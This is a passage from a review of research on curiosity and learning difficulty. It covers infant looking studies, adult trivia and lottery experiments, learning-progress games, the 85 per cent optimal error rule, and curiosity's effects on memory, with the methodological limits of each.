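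Chance could also have hidden a small preference for the familiar. Each infant was tested on only three lengths of exposure, with one look at a familiar animal and one at a new animal for each length. Most points on the curve are therefore based on single looks from about 35 infants, and infants' looking times vary a lot. The experimenters accept that a subtle preference may exist, but they doubt the large ones that some earlier papers reported.

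### Should infants ever prefer the familiar?

Karni, Mattar and colleagues (2025), in *A Rational Information Gathering Account of Infant Habituation*, list several studies that found an early preference for the familiar and others that did not. They point out that nobody had tested the whole sequence Hunter and Ames proposed, from preferring the familiar to preferring the novel, in a single study.

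Karni and colleagues also ask why an infant would ever prefer something she has already seen, since each look teaches her less than the one before. They answer, as Dubey and Griffiths did for adults, that the need to know about something grows with exposure to it. Their model multiplies the information gained by looking by the expected number of future encounters, so the value of looking can rise before it falls.

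The theory can explain a familiarity preference, if there is one, but Karni and colleagues collected no data. Their theory differs from RANCH only in the weight it gives to future encounters. To compare the two, an experimenter could show all infants an object equally often but give some of them reason to expect that it won't come back. RANCH predicts that both groups will look for the same amount of time, whereas Karni and colleagues' theory predicts that the infants who expect to see the object again will look longer.

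A much larger test of Hunter and Ames's theory is under way. The ManyBabies 5 Team, a group of laboratories that pool their participants, set out its plan in *ManyBabies 5* before collecting data. The study varies the infants' age, how familiar they are with a stimulus and how complex it is, because these factors should determine when infants switch from preferring familiar things to preferring new ones. Lancaster University's *ManyBabies 5* page gives August 2026 as the end of the project there, but the team had published no results by early December 2026. A sample that large might reveal a familiarity preference too small for RANCH's experimenters to detect. If it doesn't, the theory will be hard to defend for simple pictures.

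### Curious infants three years later

If following information helps infants learn, those who follow it most closely might know more later. De Boer and colleagues tested this with the infants who had watched the shape jump between corners at eight months. They estimated how much longer each infant looked when an event was more informative, and treated this as a measure of curiosity. At three and a half, 60 of the children took a standard intelligence test.

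The researchers originally planned to test for a straight-line relationship between curiosity in infancy and IQ, but switched to a more flexible curve before running the analysis. The straight-line test found no significant relationship (p = 0.27). With the flexible curve, curiosity accounted for 22 per cent of the variation in IQ. Parents' education made no significant difference, and the result held after controlling for how fast the infants processed what they saw and how well they had learned the task. A simpler curve, which is less likely to fit noise, accounted for 10 per cent.

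Almost all of the relationship between curiosity and IQ came from the most curious third of the sample. Among those 20 children, the more curious had higher IQ scores, while in the other two thirds curiosity and IQ were unrelated. De Boer and colleagues suggest that strong curiosity boosts development and that weak curiosity does no harm. However, the children were mostly from well-educated families and had above-average scores, so the study could easily have missed harm at the lower end. The pattern also depends on only 20 children and a change of method, so it needs to be replicated.

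Even if the finding holds, it is about infants who look longer the more they can learn, and the researchers did not test whether those infants preferred events of intermediate surprise. They also did not intervene, so the link might not be causal. Infants who notice more in the first place might both follow the information better and score higher later. The relationship was clearest for vocabulary and general knowledge, which children pick up partly by prompting adults to talk to them, and this hints at a causal link. But the analysis was exploratory, and the curves for visual reasoning and working memory had a similar shape.

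### How secure is each side of the curve?

The predictable side of the curve is well established. Infants lost interest in toys, sounds and shapes when a simple model could predict what would happen, and they looked less and less at an animal they had seen before. Monkeys also lost interest in predictable events. A learner guided by progress or by information gain would do the same, so we can't use this half of the curve to choose between the theories.

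There is less evidence that attention falls for very surprising events than for very predictable ones. It comes from experiments by Kidd and a few collaborators, who used nearly the same display and the same counting model each time. The effect was slight with one box and larger with three. It also has to be reconciled with a long line of research in which infants stare at events that should be impossible, such as one solid toy passing through another. De Boer and colleagues note that infants learn well from such events. The results might differ because a toy passing through a wall breaks a rule the infant has relied on for months, while an empty space after ten toys breaks a pattern she has known for only twenty seconds. No experiment described here compared the two directly.

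The evidence supports a modest version of the Goldilocks effect. When infants watch a stream of events whose probabilities they can learn along the way, they are somewhat more likely to keep watching when an event is moderately surprising, and monkeys probably are too. The evidence doesn't support a general rule that infants prefer whatever they have partly encoded, because the most careful test with repeated pictures found no such preference. Where researchers have measured information gain directly, it has predicted infants' looking better than surprise has, but they have not yet compared it fairly with an inverted-U effect of surprise.

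## Are adults most curious about what they half know?

Unlike infants, adults can rate their own curiosity. Most experiments that ask them to do so use trivia questions and follow the design of Kang and colleagues, who scanned the brains of 19 students from the California Institute of Technology while showing them 40 questions. For each question, the students silently guessed the answer and rated their curiosity from 1 to 7 and their confidence in the guess from 0 to 100 per cent. Then they saw the question again, followed by the answer.

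### Curiosity about trivia

Curiosity was highest at a confidence of about 50 per cent. For three quarters of the students, the estimated peak lay between 45 and 55 per cent. The curve that best fitted the ratings was

curiosity = −0.49 − 0.39P + 4.77P(1 − P)

where P is confidence and curiosity is measured in standard deviations from the student's own average. On this curve, a question at 50 per cent confidence arouses one standard deviation more curiosity than a question at zero confidence, and 1.4 more than a question the student is sure about.

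The correlation between curiosity and P(1 − P) was 0.44, so P(1 − P) accounted for about a fifth of the variation in curiosity. Much of the rest presumably came from what the questions were about. This makes the correlation hard to interpret, because the experimenters did not control which answers each person half knew. Someone who half knows the answer to a question about cinema probably likes films and may be curious for that reason.

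The formula also lets the curve bend smoothly but not rise steeply to the verge of knowing and then drop, as Metcalfe's theory predicts. The theories disagree most about answers on the tip of the tongue. Students could report that state, but so few did that Kang and colleagues left those responses out. The peak is well established for trivia. The 2025 review by Ten and colleagues cites four other groups that found one, besides Kang's group and Dubey and Griffiths.

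Students were also more willing to spend tokens or wait for answers they said they were curious about. In a further experiment, ten students had 25 tokens to spend on the answers to 50 questions, and another 20 had to wait between 5 and 25 seconds for each answer they wanted. Curiosity predicted spending or waiting for 28 of the 30 students. Students waited another 3.7 seconds for each standard deviation of extra curiosity.

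In the scanner, questions that aroused more curiosity produced more activity in the left caudate, a region involved in anticipating rewards. Kang and colleagues accept that greater attention alone could explain this result, which is partly why they ran the experiment with tokens and waiting. The scans came from only 19 people, and the main analysis did not correct for the number of brain locations it tested. Wene, Ivie and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Correlates of Curiosity*, write that nobody knows how far the link with reward areas extends to other tasks and samples.

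The more curious a student had been about a question she guessed wrong, the more active areas of her brain linked to memory were when the answer appeared. Kang and colleagues therefore predicted that curiosity would help people remember the answers to questions they had guessed wrong. They gave the questions to 16 more students and, without having warned them, asked them to come back 11 to 16 days later. Of the answers they had first guessed wrong, the 12 who returned remembered most from the third of questions that had made them most curious and fewest from the third that had made them least curious. Curiosity still predicted memory after the researchers allowed for confidence, so the effect wasn't just due to people remembering what they half knew.

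### Changing which answers people will need

Dubey and Griffiths tested whether they could remove the peak in curiosity. They argue that curiosity should favour half-known material only when people are more likely to need what they already know something about. In their first experiment, 303 people online rated how curious they were about each of Kang's 40 questions and how confident they were that they knew the answer. They then went through the questions again and could reveal any answer by waiting ten seconds. Finally, they took a test on ten of the questions and earned a bonus of 8 cents for each correct answer.

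Before the second round, participants learned how the computer would choose the ten questions. In one group it was more likely to choose questions on which the person had reported high confidence, while in the other every question was equally likely. Dubey and Griffiths analysed the choices of 253 people, after excluding those who had revealed every answer or none.

In the first round, before anyone knew about the test, curiosity peaked at intermediate confidence in both groups. In the second round, in the group whose test favoured confident answers, the fitted chance of revealing an answer peaked just below 50 per cent confidence, where it was about 14 percentage points higher than at zero confidence. In the other group, where all questions were equally likely to be tested, the chance fell by 27 points between zero and full confidence, and the relationship did not curve significantly.

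These results are close to what the value-of-knowledge theory predicts for answers that people can learn by seeing them once. If people are equally likely to need every answer, the gain from revealing one falls steadily as confidence, c, rises. If their chance of needing an answer is proportional to c, the gain is proportional to c(1 − c), which is highest when confidence is 50 per cent.

But anyone trying to earn the bonus would make the same choices, curious or not. In the second group, for example, an answer a person had no idea about was worth 2 cents on average, because it had a one-in-four chance of earning 8 cents. Dubey and Griffiths count any search for information as curiosity, so by their definition this is no objection. But they didn't ask people to rate their curiosity again after announcing the test, so the experiment shows that people's choices changed but not whether their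 feelings did.

In their second experiment, 209 people played three games of varying difficulty. In each game, they had to find the keys that unlocked two boxes. Each box needed one key press in the easy game, a sequence of three in the medium game and a sequence of six in the hard game. After a few warm-up guesses at each game, players divided 30 practice guesses among the three as they liked, then played one of them for a bonus.

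| Condition | Guesses at the easy game | Medium game | Hard game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four warm-up guesses per game; bonus game chosen at random | 6.7 | 14.0 | 9.3 |
| Eight warm-up guesses per game; bonus game chosen at random | 4.2 | 12.5 | 13.3 |
| Four warm-up guesses per game; hard game 80 per cent likely | 4.5 | 9.4 | 16.2 |

Players in all three conditions tended to start with the easy game and move to harder ones. Those with more experience, or more reason to expect the hard game, moved to it sooner. A fixed preference for medium difficulty would not predict the last row, where people made a third fewer guesses in the medium game than in the first row, even though it was equally hard.

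The second row is less informative. A player who never repeats a wrong key needs about 2.5 guesses to find each key, so the three games take roughly 5, 15 and 30 guesses. If she remembers what she has found, then after eight warm-up guesses per game she needs about 29 more to finish all three, and she has 30. After only four warm-up guesses per game, she would need about 38. The longer warm-up may therefore have attracted people to the hard game simply because it made finishing that game feasible.

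### Feeling curious and choosing to look

The psychologist Emily Liquin measured feelings and choices separately in the three experiments of *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity*, which had a total of 419 participants. In the first, students had to press a key either 15 times (about 3 seconds) or 60 times (about 12 seconds) to see the answer to a trivia question. They knew the number before they rated their curiosity. Average curiosity was 3.53 out of 7 when the answer took 15 presses and 3.56 when it took 60.

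In the third experiment, participants saw the answer only if they solved a word-search puzzle within nine seconds. They learned beforehand whether more than 70 per cent or less than 30 per cent of earlier players had solved it in time. They solved 95 per cent of the easy puzzles they tried and 42 per cent of the hard ones. Among those who had to try every puzzle, average curiosity was 4.18 before easy puzzles and 4.17 before hard ones. In both experiments, the data favoured no effect of effort on curiosity by more than 100 to 1.

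Effort did affect what people chose to do. When Liquin allowed another group to skip puzzles, they tried for an average of 9.1 of the ten answers behind easy puzzles and 8.0 of the ten behind hard ones. In the second experiment, people who could skip had to keep pressing a key to reveal an answer. They revealed an average of 4.9 of ten answers that took little effort and 4.1 of ten that took more.

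This is hard to explain with theories in which curiosity depends on how much a person can actually expect to learn. A hard puzzle more than halved the chance of learning the answer but left curiosity unchanged. Liquin suggests that curiosity depends on what people would learn if they got the answer, and that they consider the effort separately when deciding whether to look. She also points out that the effort here was unrelated to the question. Effort that comes from the difficulty of the subject, as in a chemistry course, might well reduce curiosity.

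A normative theory can be right about people's choices even if it is wrong about their feelings. But experimenters who infer curiosity from what people are willing to do, as Dubey and Griffiths did in their second round, may be measuring how hard the answer is to get and how useful it is, as well as how much people want to know it.

### When curiosity rises with uncertainty

Lotteries give a different curve. In *Curiosity or savouring?*, van Lieshout, Traast and colleagues (2021) showed people a vase of 20 red and blue marbles. Each colour had its own value in cents, and the computer drew one marble at random. Both values were gains in some lotteries and losses in others. Participants won or lost the money whether or not they saw the draw, and they could not change the result.

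In three experiments with about 33 people each, curiosity rose steadily with uncertainty and did not fall at the highest levels. In a fourth experiment, people could see the result only by waiting an extra three to six seconds. They chose to wait in 45 per cent of trials, and more often when uncertainty was high.

The two shapes are easier to reconcile than they look. van Lieshout and colleagues measured uncertainty by the variance of the prize, which for two prizes is

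uncertainty = p(1 − p) × (difference between the prizes)²

where p is the chance of drawing red. The first part is the expression that Kang and colleagues used, with p in place of confidence. Someone who bets on the commoner colour in the vase will be right between 50 and 90 per cent of the time, because the vases ranged from an even split to 18 marbles against 2. She can't be less than 50 per cent confident. The lotteries therefore cover only the right-hand half of the trivia curve, where curiosity also rises as confidence falls towards 50 per cent.

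The left-hand half of the trivia curve comes from people who have no idea of the answer. Nobody looking at a vase is in that position, because the picture shows the possible outcomes and their odds, and the experimenter has already raised the question. If everyone therefore gives the lottery the same attention, the information-gap account also predicts that curiosity will keep rising as uncertainty increases.

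This measure of uncertainty also depends on the size of the prizes. An even vase with prizes of 90 and 10 cents has an uncertainty of 1,600, while one with prizes of 50 and 30 cents has an uncertainty of 100, although both have the same odds and an entropy of 1 bit. Because the analysis combines odds and stakes in a single number, it does not show how much each contributed.

The lotteries are a problem for any theory that explains all curiosity by progress or by future need. The draw taught people nothing they could use on the next vase, and practice couldn't improve their guesses. Dubey and Griffiths make an argument about detective stories that could serve as a reply. Nobody needs to know who committed a fictional murder, but the stories imitate a situation where knowing would be vital. Similarly, news about one's own money is usually worth having, so people may want it from habit even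 when it is useless. This is plausible, but it would let the theory explain almost any curiosity about useless facts.

People were also more curious about gains than about equally uncertain losses. None of the formulas for partial knowledge, progress or need predicts this, but it fits the part of Golman and Loewenstein's theory in which people care whether a belief is pleasant to hold. Uncertainty itself may not be pleasant, though. *Uncertainty increases curiosity, but decreases happiness* describes similar lotteries in which some people rated their curiosity about the result and others rated how happy they were that the lottery would be played. Greater uncertainty raised curiosity and lowered happiness, which fits Loewenstein's description of curiosity as a feeling of deprivation.

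Curiosity can also depend on what people expect to learn. Liquin's 2026 paper cites her earlier work with Tania Lombrozo, in which people were more curious when they noticed a gap in their knowledge and when they expected to learn something by looking further. Liquin and Lombrozo, in *Explanation-Seeking Curiosity in Childhood*, add that adults' curiosity depends partly on how useful they expect the information to be. People don't have to half know something to expect the most learning or usefulness from it. A person who has no idea why her car won't start can expect to learn a lot from a mechanic. Liquin and Lombrozo note that researchers had studied the idea of a moderate information gap mainly in adults, and had not yet applied it to the wish for explanations.

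### Four games, one of them random

Trivia questions and lottery draws are over in a moment, so they can't show whether people follow their progress. In the 2021 experiment by Ten and colleagues, people had 250 trials in which they could improve at guessing which of two foods a cartoon monster liked. There were four games, each with its own family of monsters. In the easiest, only one feature varied, and it decided the answer. For example, monsters with a big flame might like fries and those with a small flame might like salad. In the next, two features varied but only one mattered. In the third, the answer depended on both features together. In the fourth, the answer was random.

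Everyone began with 15 required guesses at each game and then chose freely which to play. The experimenters told 196 people to learn as much as they could about all four families and to expect a test. They gave the other 186 no goal beyond finishing the trials.

| Game | Share of choices, people expecting a test | Share of choices, people with no set goal |
|---|---|---|
| One feature | 20.6% | 33.0% |
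| Two features, one irrelevant | 19.3% | 21.4% |
| Two features together | 23.2% | 22.2% |
| Random | 36.9% | 23.4% |

People who expected a test used about 92 of their 250 choices on a random game that they could not learn. This was reasonable, because they believed the test would cover all four games, they were doing worst at this one, and nobody had told them it was random. They still learned more overall than people with no set goal. By the end, 88 of the 196 who expected a test had mastered all three learnable games (at least 13 correct out of 15), compared with 52 of the 186 with no set goal.

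The result doesn't show whether people were seeking the hardest game or a middling success rate. With only two foods to choose from, guessing is right half the time. The random game therefore had the lowest available success rate, 50 per cent, which is also the rate at which motivation is strongest in Atkinson's formula.

To see what guided people's choices, Ten and colleagues gave each game a value at each moment:

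value = a × (recent success rate) + b × (recent progress)

The success rate was the share of correct guesses among the last 15 at that game. Progress was the size of the change, up or down, between the success rate in the first ten of those guesses and the rate in the last nine. For someone who got five of the first ten right and eight of the last nine, progress would be 39 percentage points. The model assigned a higher probability of being chosen to games with higher values. The researchers found the a and b that best matched each person's choices.

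Models that included both success rate and progress fitted better than models with either one alone for 71 per cent of the people expecting a test and 74 per cent of the others, even after a penalty for the extra term. On average, the weight on success rate was positive for people not expecting a test and negative for those expecting one, meaning that they preferred games they were doing badly at. Being told to expect a test made no difference to the weight on progress.

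The better fit shows that progress was related to people's choices, but not that most people sought it. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average weight on progress was 0.06 in one group and 0.08 in the other, and individual weights varied widely. Many people evidently avoided games in which their score was changing. The measure is also noisy. In the random game, luck alone produces apparent progress of about 14 percentage points on average, because a fall in score counts as much as a rise.

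People who followed their progress did tend to learn more. Ten and colleagues found that 64 per cent of people who mainly sought progress mastered all three learnable games, compared with 35 per cent of those who mainly sought low success rates, who spent more of their time on the random game. But the causation could run the other way. Someone who never learns the third game has no progress there to follow, so fast learners are more likely to look like progress-seekers.

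Other studies found that people respond to learning progress. *Autistic traits foster effective curiosity-driven exploration* describes a learning game whose players were more likely to leave an environment when they were learning little there, and to choose activities in which they expected to learn more. In *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2024), 102 children guessed where characters were hiding. They preferred characters that were newer and on which they were making more progress, and the children who gave more weight to progress learned better. Novelty had a separate influence, which a rule based on progress alone does not predict.

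### Did moderate challenge produce the best scores?

Ten and colleagues also scored how far each person challenged herself, from 0 for always choosing the games she was doing best at to 1 for always choosing those she was doing worst at. Final performance on the learnable games followed an inverted U, peaking at intermediate scores. Among people who failed to master all three, those with no set goal had mostly stayed with games that were too easy, while those expecting a test had challenged themselves too much.

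Part of this curve follows from the design. The hardest game was random and didn't count towards final performance, so anyone who always chose it was bound to waste her time. If it had been slow to learn but learnable, the right-hand side of the curve might have fallen less or not at all. A game also counts as less challenging once a player does well at it, which changes the challenge score. To check whether this explained the curve, Ten and colleagues replaced the score with simple comparisons of how often people chose each game, and the inverted U remained. This check doesn't address the effect of making the hardest game random and leaving it out of final performance.

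### How far the three views come apart

The evidence that people are most curious about what they half know comes mostly from ratings of curiosity, while the evidence for progress and usefulness comes mostly from choices. Liquin found that a factor can change people's choices without changing their curiosity, so both views could be right. People may feel most curious when they have a good guess they aren't sure of, but when they choose what to study, they may also consider what they will need and whether they are making progress.

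The experiments count against the simplest version of each view. A fixed preference for half-known material can't explain why people revealed the answers they knew least about when every question was equally likely to come up. If progress were the only guide, people expecting a test should have given up on the random game much sooner. And if curiosity depended only on the value of knowledge, people should not have cared which marble came out of the vase. Ten and colleagues' 2025 proposal, that the psychological signals are shortcuts for learning as much as possible, allows for all three results because shortcuts can fail, but for the same reason the results support it only weakly.

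A modified version of the monster games could better distinguish the views. With four foods instead of two, guessing would be right only 25 per cent of the time, so a person who wanted even odds of success would leave the random game, while one who wanted the hardest game would stay. A person who wanted to make progress would choose whichever game her score was rising in, whether it stood at 30 per cent or 70. The experimenters could then announce that the test would cover only one family, to see whether people switched to it, and ask them to rate their curiosity before each choice, to see whether that changed too.

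## Is learning itself fastest at intermediate difficulty?

In the monster games, people who challenged themselves moderately ended with the best scores. But they had picked their own games, so the result doesn't show that moderate difficulty made them learn more. A preference for intermediate difficulty doesn't show this either, since people can learn a lot from practice that bores them. To find out which difficulty leads to the most learning, an experimenter has to set the difficulty for each learner, keep it at that level and give everyone the same test afterwards.

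Theorists can also assume a learning rule and derive the best difficulty from it. In *The Eighty Five Percent Rule for optimal learning*, Wilson, Shenhav and colleagues (2019) did this for tasks with two possible answers and concluded that a learner improves fastest when she gets about 85 per cent of the answers right.

### Where the 85 per cent comes from

Suppose someone watches a patch of dots and has to say whether they are drifting left or right. Most of the dots move at random, and a few move together. She perceives the true strength of the motion, Δ, plus random noise that follows a bell curve centred on zero. She answers wrongly when the noise outweighs the motion. Her precision, β, is 1 divided by the standard deviation of the noise, and her error rate is

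error rate = Φ(−βΔ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. A larger Δ means an easier item, and a larger β means a more skilled viewer. If the noise has a standard deviation of 10 and the motion a strength of 10, then βΔ is 1 and she makes 15.87 per cent errors. If the strength is 20, she makes 2.3 per cent.

Learning raises β. Wilson and colleagues assume that the learner improves by gradient descent, which means that she adjusts herself in proportion to how much each adjustment would reduce her errors. She therefore learns fastest on items where a small gain in precision reduces the error rate most. That reduction is

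fall in errors per unit of precision = Δ × φ(βΔ)

where φ is the height of the bell curve. If the motion is very weak, Δ is close to zero. She is almost guessing, and slightly less noise hardly helps. If the motion is very strong, φ(βΔ) is close to zero, because she is nearly always right already. The slope of this expression with respect to Δ is φ(βΔ) × (1 − β²Δ²), which reaches zero when βΔ = 1. The best error rate is therefore Φ(−1), or 15.87 per cent.

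As she improves, the best item gets harder but the best error rate stays the same. If she halves her noise from 10 to 5, the best strength also falls from 10 to 5, and she still gets 15.87 per cent wrong. A trainer therefore doesn't need to measure her precision, only to make the items harder when she errs too rarely and easier when she errs too often.

With the error rate held constant, precision grows with the square root of training time. Wilson and colleagues derive a formula for this growth, which also gives how much training at the wrong error rate slows learning.

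| Error rate during training | Time needed to reach a given precision, compared with the best rate |
|---|---|
| 1% | 3.90 times as long |
| 5% | 1.43 times |
| 10% | 1.08 times |
| 15.87% | 1 |
| 25% | 1.13 times |
| 40% | 2.47 times |
| 50% | No learning |

The optimum is broad, so keeping errors anywhere between 10 and 25 per cent adds at most 13 per cent to training time. Never adjusting the difficulty slows learning far more. If the viewer starts at the best level and keeps seeing motion of the same strength, by the time her precision has tripled she makes only 0.13 per cent errors and improves at less than 2 per cent of her original speed. With harder items, she would still be improving at a third of her original speed.

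The best level is intermediate in the sense that it lies about two thirds of the way from guessing, which already gives 50 per cent correct, to perfection. In this model, a learner who sought even odds of success, as Atkinson's formula recommends, would be at the one level where she learned nothing. As in the random monster game, the feedback she learned nothing from would also be the hardest to predict, with an entropy of 1 bit per answer compared with 0.63 bits at the best level.

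### How much the number depends on the noise

The figure of 15.87 per cent comes from assuming that the noise follows a bell curve. Wilson and colleagues repeated the derivation for Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and more large errors, and for Cauchy noise, in which extreme errors are much more common. The best item still has βΔ = 1, but the best error rate rises to 18.39 per cent for Laplace noise and 25 per cent for Cauchy noise.

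Assuming the wrong noise distribution slows learning only a little. By the same formulas, a learner with Laplace noise who trained at an error rate of 15.87 per cent would improve at 99 per cent of the maximum speed, and a learner with Cauchy noise at 84 per cent. Adjusting the difficulty also matters less with Cauchy noise, because precision then grows with the cube root of time even if the items never change.

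A learner may be unable to reduce some noise, such as random activity in her neurons. This noise limits how good she can become, but Wilson and colleagues show that it doesn't change the error rate at which she learns fastest.

### Three simulated learners

Wilson and colleagues then tested the rule on three artificial learners. The simplest was a perceptron, a network with a single layer of adjustable connections, which sorted patterns of 100 random numbers into two groups. They trained it at 50 error rates, from 1 to 50 per cent, with 1,000 simulations of 1,000 trials at each. It learned fastest at the predicted error rate, even though a perceptron changes its connections only when it makes a mistake and so might be expected to learn most from the hardest items.

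The next network had two layers and classified handwritten digits, as odd or even in one task and as below five or not in the other. After 5,000 trials, it was most accurate on new digits when it had trained at 85 per cent accuracy, about 10 percentage points more accurate than at the worst training level. The researchers tested error rates from 5 to 30 per cent in steps of five, so the result shows only that the optimum was near 15 per cent.

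To choose digits of the right difficulty, they first trained another network almost to perfection and used its responses to rate every image. Most learners have no such expert to rate their material. A teacher with new exercises would have to try them on pupils to find out how hard they were.

The last learner was an existing model of how monkeys learn to judge moving dots. It has 7,200 simulated neurons that respond to motion, noise it can't reduce, and a learning rule based on reward. It too was most precise after training near the predicted level. The differences in its later performance were small, but Wilson and colleagues thought an experiment could detect them.

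### What the rule assumes

As the theory assumes, all three learners chose between two answers and adjusted step by step to make fewer errors. Wilson and colleagues leave open what happens with more than two answers. The title of the University of Arizona's press release, *Learning is Optimized When We Fail 15% of the Time*, does not mention the limit to two answers, although Wilson refers to "these two-choice tasks" in the release.

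Some learners have no best difficulty of this kind. A Bayesian learner with perfect memory reaches the same conclusions from a set of examples whatever their order, so starting with the easy ones doesn't help it, though a better set of examples can. The ideal learners that researchers use to model infants' looking are of this type, except those whose memories fade.

The theory also assumes that the learner gets one item at a time. Wilson and colleagues suggest that including harder items might help if she received feedback only after a batch of items and learned a lot from each batch. And they assume that learning reduces the noise without changing its shape, which they think is likely in their simple tasks but not necessarily in complex ones.

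A more restrictive assumption is that there is only one skill, and that practice on any item improves it. Planning is then easy, because the fastest improvement at each moment also gives the best final result. The student dividing her time between history and chemistry, by contrast, could lose marks by always taking the largest immediate gain. Much of what people learn doesn't fit the single-skill assumption. Memorising one French noun does little to make the next one clearer, so practice doesn't increase any general precision.

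The model also leaves out forgetting, boredom and discouragement. A person who finds 15 per cent errors dull or humiliating may stop practising, and her best error rate would then depend partly on what keeps her going. Wilson and colleagues hope that the most motivating difficulty is also the best for learning. They cite work in which people learning to control a computer with their brain signals learned most at the difficulty they rated as ideal. They also suggest testing whether flow, the state of being absorbed in a task, peaks at 85 per cent accuracy.

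### Tests with people

Wilson and colleagues tested no people, and called such a test an important next step. *Evidence of an optimal error rate for motor skill learning* (2023), one of several relevant studies of movement, extends their theory to motor skills. The experimenters used a task that became easier or harder as each person's performance changed, which kept the error rate within limits during training. They report evidence of an optimal error rate in a large dataset. This supports the idea that some mixture of success and failure is best, but the best error rate for a motor skill need not be 15.87 per cent.

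Van der Kooij, van Mastrigt and colleagues report a less favourable result in *Enforcing a high success percentage interferes with reward-based motor learning*. Their participants had to adjust a movement knowing only whether it had succeeded. The researchers expected 50 per cent success to be best for learning, because it gives the most information, and 80 per cent to be best for motivation, because too many failures put people off. They found that enforcing a high success percentage interfered with learning.

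This counts against applying the 85 per cent rule to movement, but not against the rule itself. When a learner choosing between two answers is told she was wrong, she knows the right one. If she is told only that she missed a target, she doesn't know whether to aim further left or right, so she has to vary her movements and keep those that work. If nearly everything she tries succeeds, she can't tell which movements were better. At 50 per cent success, feedback on each attempt gives her 1 bit of information on average, against 0.72 bits at 80 per cent, and she depends on this information more than a learner whose mistakes reveal the answer.

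OPTIMAL, a theory of motor learning, predicts that people learn more when success is easier to achieve, because they feel more competent and motivated. Earlier results were mixed. Parma, Bacelar and colleagues, in *That looks easy!*, suspected that this was because people given a harder criterion for success sometimes met it often enough anyway, so they also varied the amount of practice. They too report evidence against a benefit from the easier criterion.

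None of these experiments gave people the two-choice task for which Wilson and colleagues derived their optimal error rate. In humans, the evidence that some failure helps learning is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular failure rate.

### Do curious people remember more?

The 85 per cent rule hardly applies to trivia, because learning the capital of one country doesn't improve a person's judgement about the next. For single facts, researchers have instead compared how well people remember answers they were more or less curious about. Kang's group had already found that people best remembered the answers they were most curious about.

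In *States of Curiosity Modulate Hippocampus-Dependent Learning via the Dopaminergic Circuit*, Gruber, Gelman and Ranganath (2014) tested whether curiosity also helps people remember things they weren't curious about. Each participant rated trivia questions until the researchers had 56 that made her curious and 56 that didn't, leaving out any she was sure she could answer. In a brain scanner, she then saw each question and waited 14 seconds for the answer. Halfway through the wait, a stranger's face appeared, and she judged whether the person looked likely to know the answer. About 20 minutes after the session, she took surprise tests on the faces and then on the answers. A second group took the same tests a day later.

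| | After high curiosity | After low curiosity |
|---|---|---|
| Answers recalled, same day | 70.6% | 54.1% |
| Answers recalled, next day | 45.9% | 28.1% |
| Faces recognized, same day | 42.4% | 38.2% |
| Faces recognized, next day | 39.6% | 38.0% |

The scores for faces are the share of old faces people recognized minus the share of new faces they wrongly claimed to have seen.

The advantage for answers is large and lasted overnight, but the advantage for faces is much smaller and less certain. On the same day, the advantage for faces was significant on a one-tailed test (p = 0.032), which looks for an effect in only one direction, but it would not have been significant at the usual threshold on a two-tailed test. On the next day, it was significant only for faces that people were confident they had seen (35.2 against 31.2 per cent).

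The better memory for faces is nevertheless the more interesting result. A person may remember the answer to a question about cinema because she already knows a lot about films, but that knowledge doesn't help her recognize a stranger. Attention to the question doesn't explain the result well either, since it should have drawn her away from the face. Gruber and colleagues suggest that curiosity puts the brain's reward and memory systems into a state that improves memory for whatever comes next. In their scans, activity in the midbrain and the nucleus accumbens, two regions involved in reward, rose with curiosity while people read the questions. However, only 19 people were scanned, and the link between midbrain activity and the benefit for faces was weaker when the researchers used a statistic less sensitive to extreme values.

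Later work suggests that curiosity does not reliably improve memory for unrelated material. *Temporal proximity to the elicitation of curiosity is key for enhancing memory* found that the benefit depended on when the face appeared relative to the question. The timing still mattered after the researchers allowed for people's alertness and how pleasant they found the faces, but all three factors together explained only about 7 per cent of the variation in the benefit. *States of epistemic curiosity interfere with memory for incidental scholastic facts* reports that curiosity made memory worse when the unrelated material was facts of the kind taught in school. A fact takes more effort to absorb than a face, so it may compete with the question the person is waiting to have answered. Presenting dull material while a class waits for the end of a good story might therefore not help students remember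 it.

### Does prior knowledge explain the benefit?

People tend to be curious about what they partly know, and they may also remember it more easily. Curiosity and memory could therefore be correlated even if curiosity did not improve memory. To separate the effect of curiosity from that of prior knowledge, researchers need to measure how much people knew beforehand as well as how much they thought they knew.

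One online experiment tested 87 adults using 100 trivia questions. Participants guessed each answer, estimated how close their guess was and rated their curiosity, then saw the answer for five seconds. Three independent raters later judged how close each guess was. For a question about which president had a favourite jelly bean, for example, "Jimmy Carter" would count as closer than "Napoleon". The main analysis used only wrong guesses that participants knew were wrong.

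Curiosity correlated more strongly with people's own estimates of closeness (0.23) than with the raters' judgements (0.09). But real closeness predicted whether people remembered the answer in a surprise test, and their own estimates added little once the researchers allowed for it. Curiosity still predicted memory after they allowed for both kinds of closeness. An increase of one standard deviation in curiosity multiplied the odds of remembering by about 1.3, which would take a person from the average score of 61 per cent to about 67. Real closeness had almost exactly the same effect.

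Prior knowledge therefore explains part of what people remember, but not all of the benefit of curiosity. *How Curiosity Enhances Hippocampus-Dependent Memory*, a review by Gruber and Ranganath (2019), reaches the same conclusion about trivia. *Curiosity in childhood and adolescence* (Gruber and Fandakova, 2021) reports that children aged 10 to 12 and adolescents aged 12 to 14 also remembered more of the answers they had been curious about. The University of Amsterdam's *Curiosity at work* (2025) describes a similar result in children, who also wanted to explore the topics that had made them curious, but it says prior knowledge might also explain their better recall.

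Chen, Twomey and colleagues (2024) got a different result with pictures. In *The limits of curiosity?*, they showed 100 adults 60 blurred photographs of everyday things such as animals and furniture. For each one, people said whether they knew what it was ("yes", "no" or "not sure"), made a guess and rated their curiosity. They then saw the sharp picture with its name for two seconds. Afterwards they saw the blurred versions again and tried to name them.

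Among pictures that people had first guessed wrong, those they had been unsure about were the easiest to learn. The fitted model predicts that a typical person would later name about 70 per cent of these, compared with 64 per cent of the ones she had said she didn't know. The estimated effect of curiosity was positive but small and not significant, and even the upper end of its plausible range was well below the effect in the trivia experiment. People were about as curious about pictures they didn't recognize at all as about those they were unsure of, so their curiosity would have been a poor predictor of what they were about to learn.

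This is some evidence that people learn best from what they partly know, but it doesn't establish a full inverted U. Pictures that people wrongly thought they knew fell between the other two groups, and the analysis did not show that they were harder to learn than the uncertain ones. In the trivia experiment, people remembered an answer better the closer their wrong guess had been to it. That resembles Metcalfe's idea that the best material is what a person almost knows, and it doesn't suggest a peak halfway between known and unknown.

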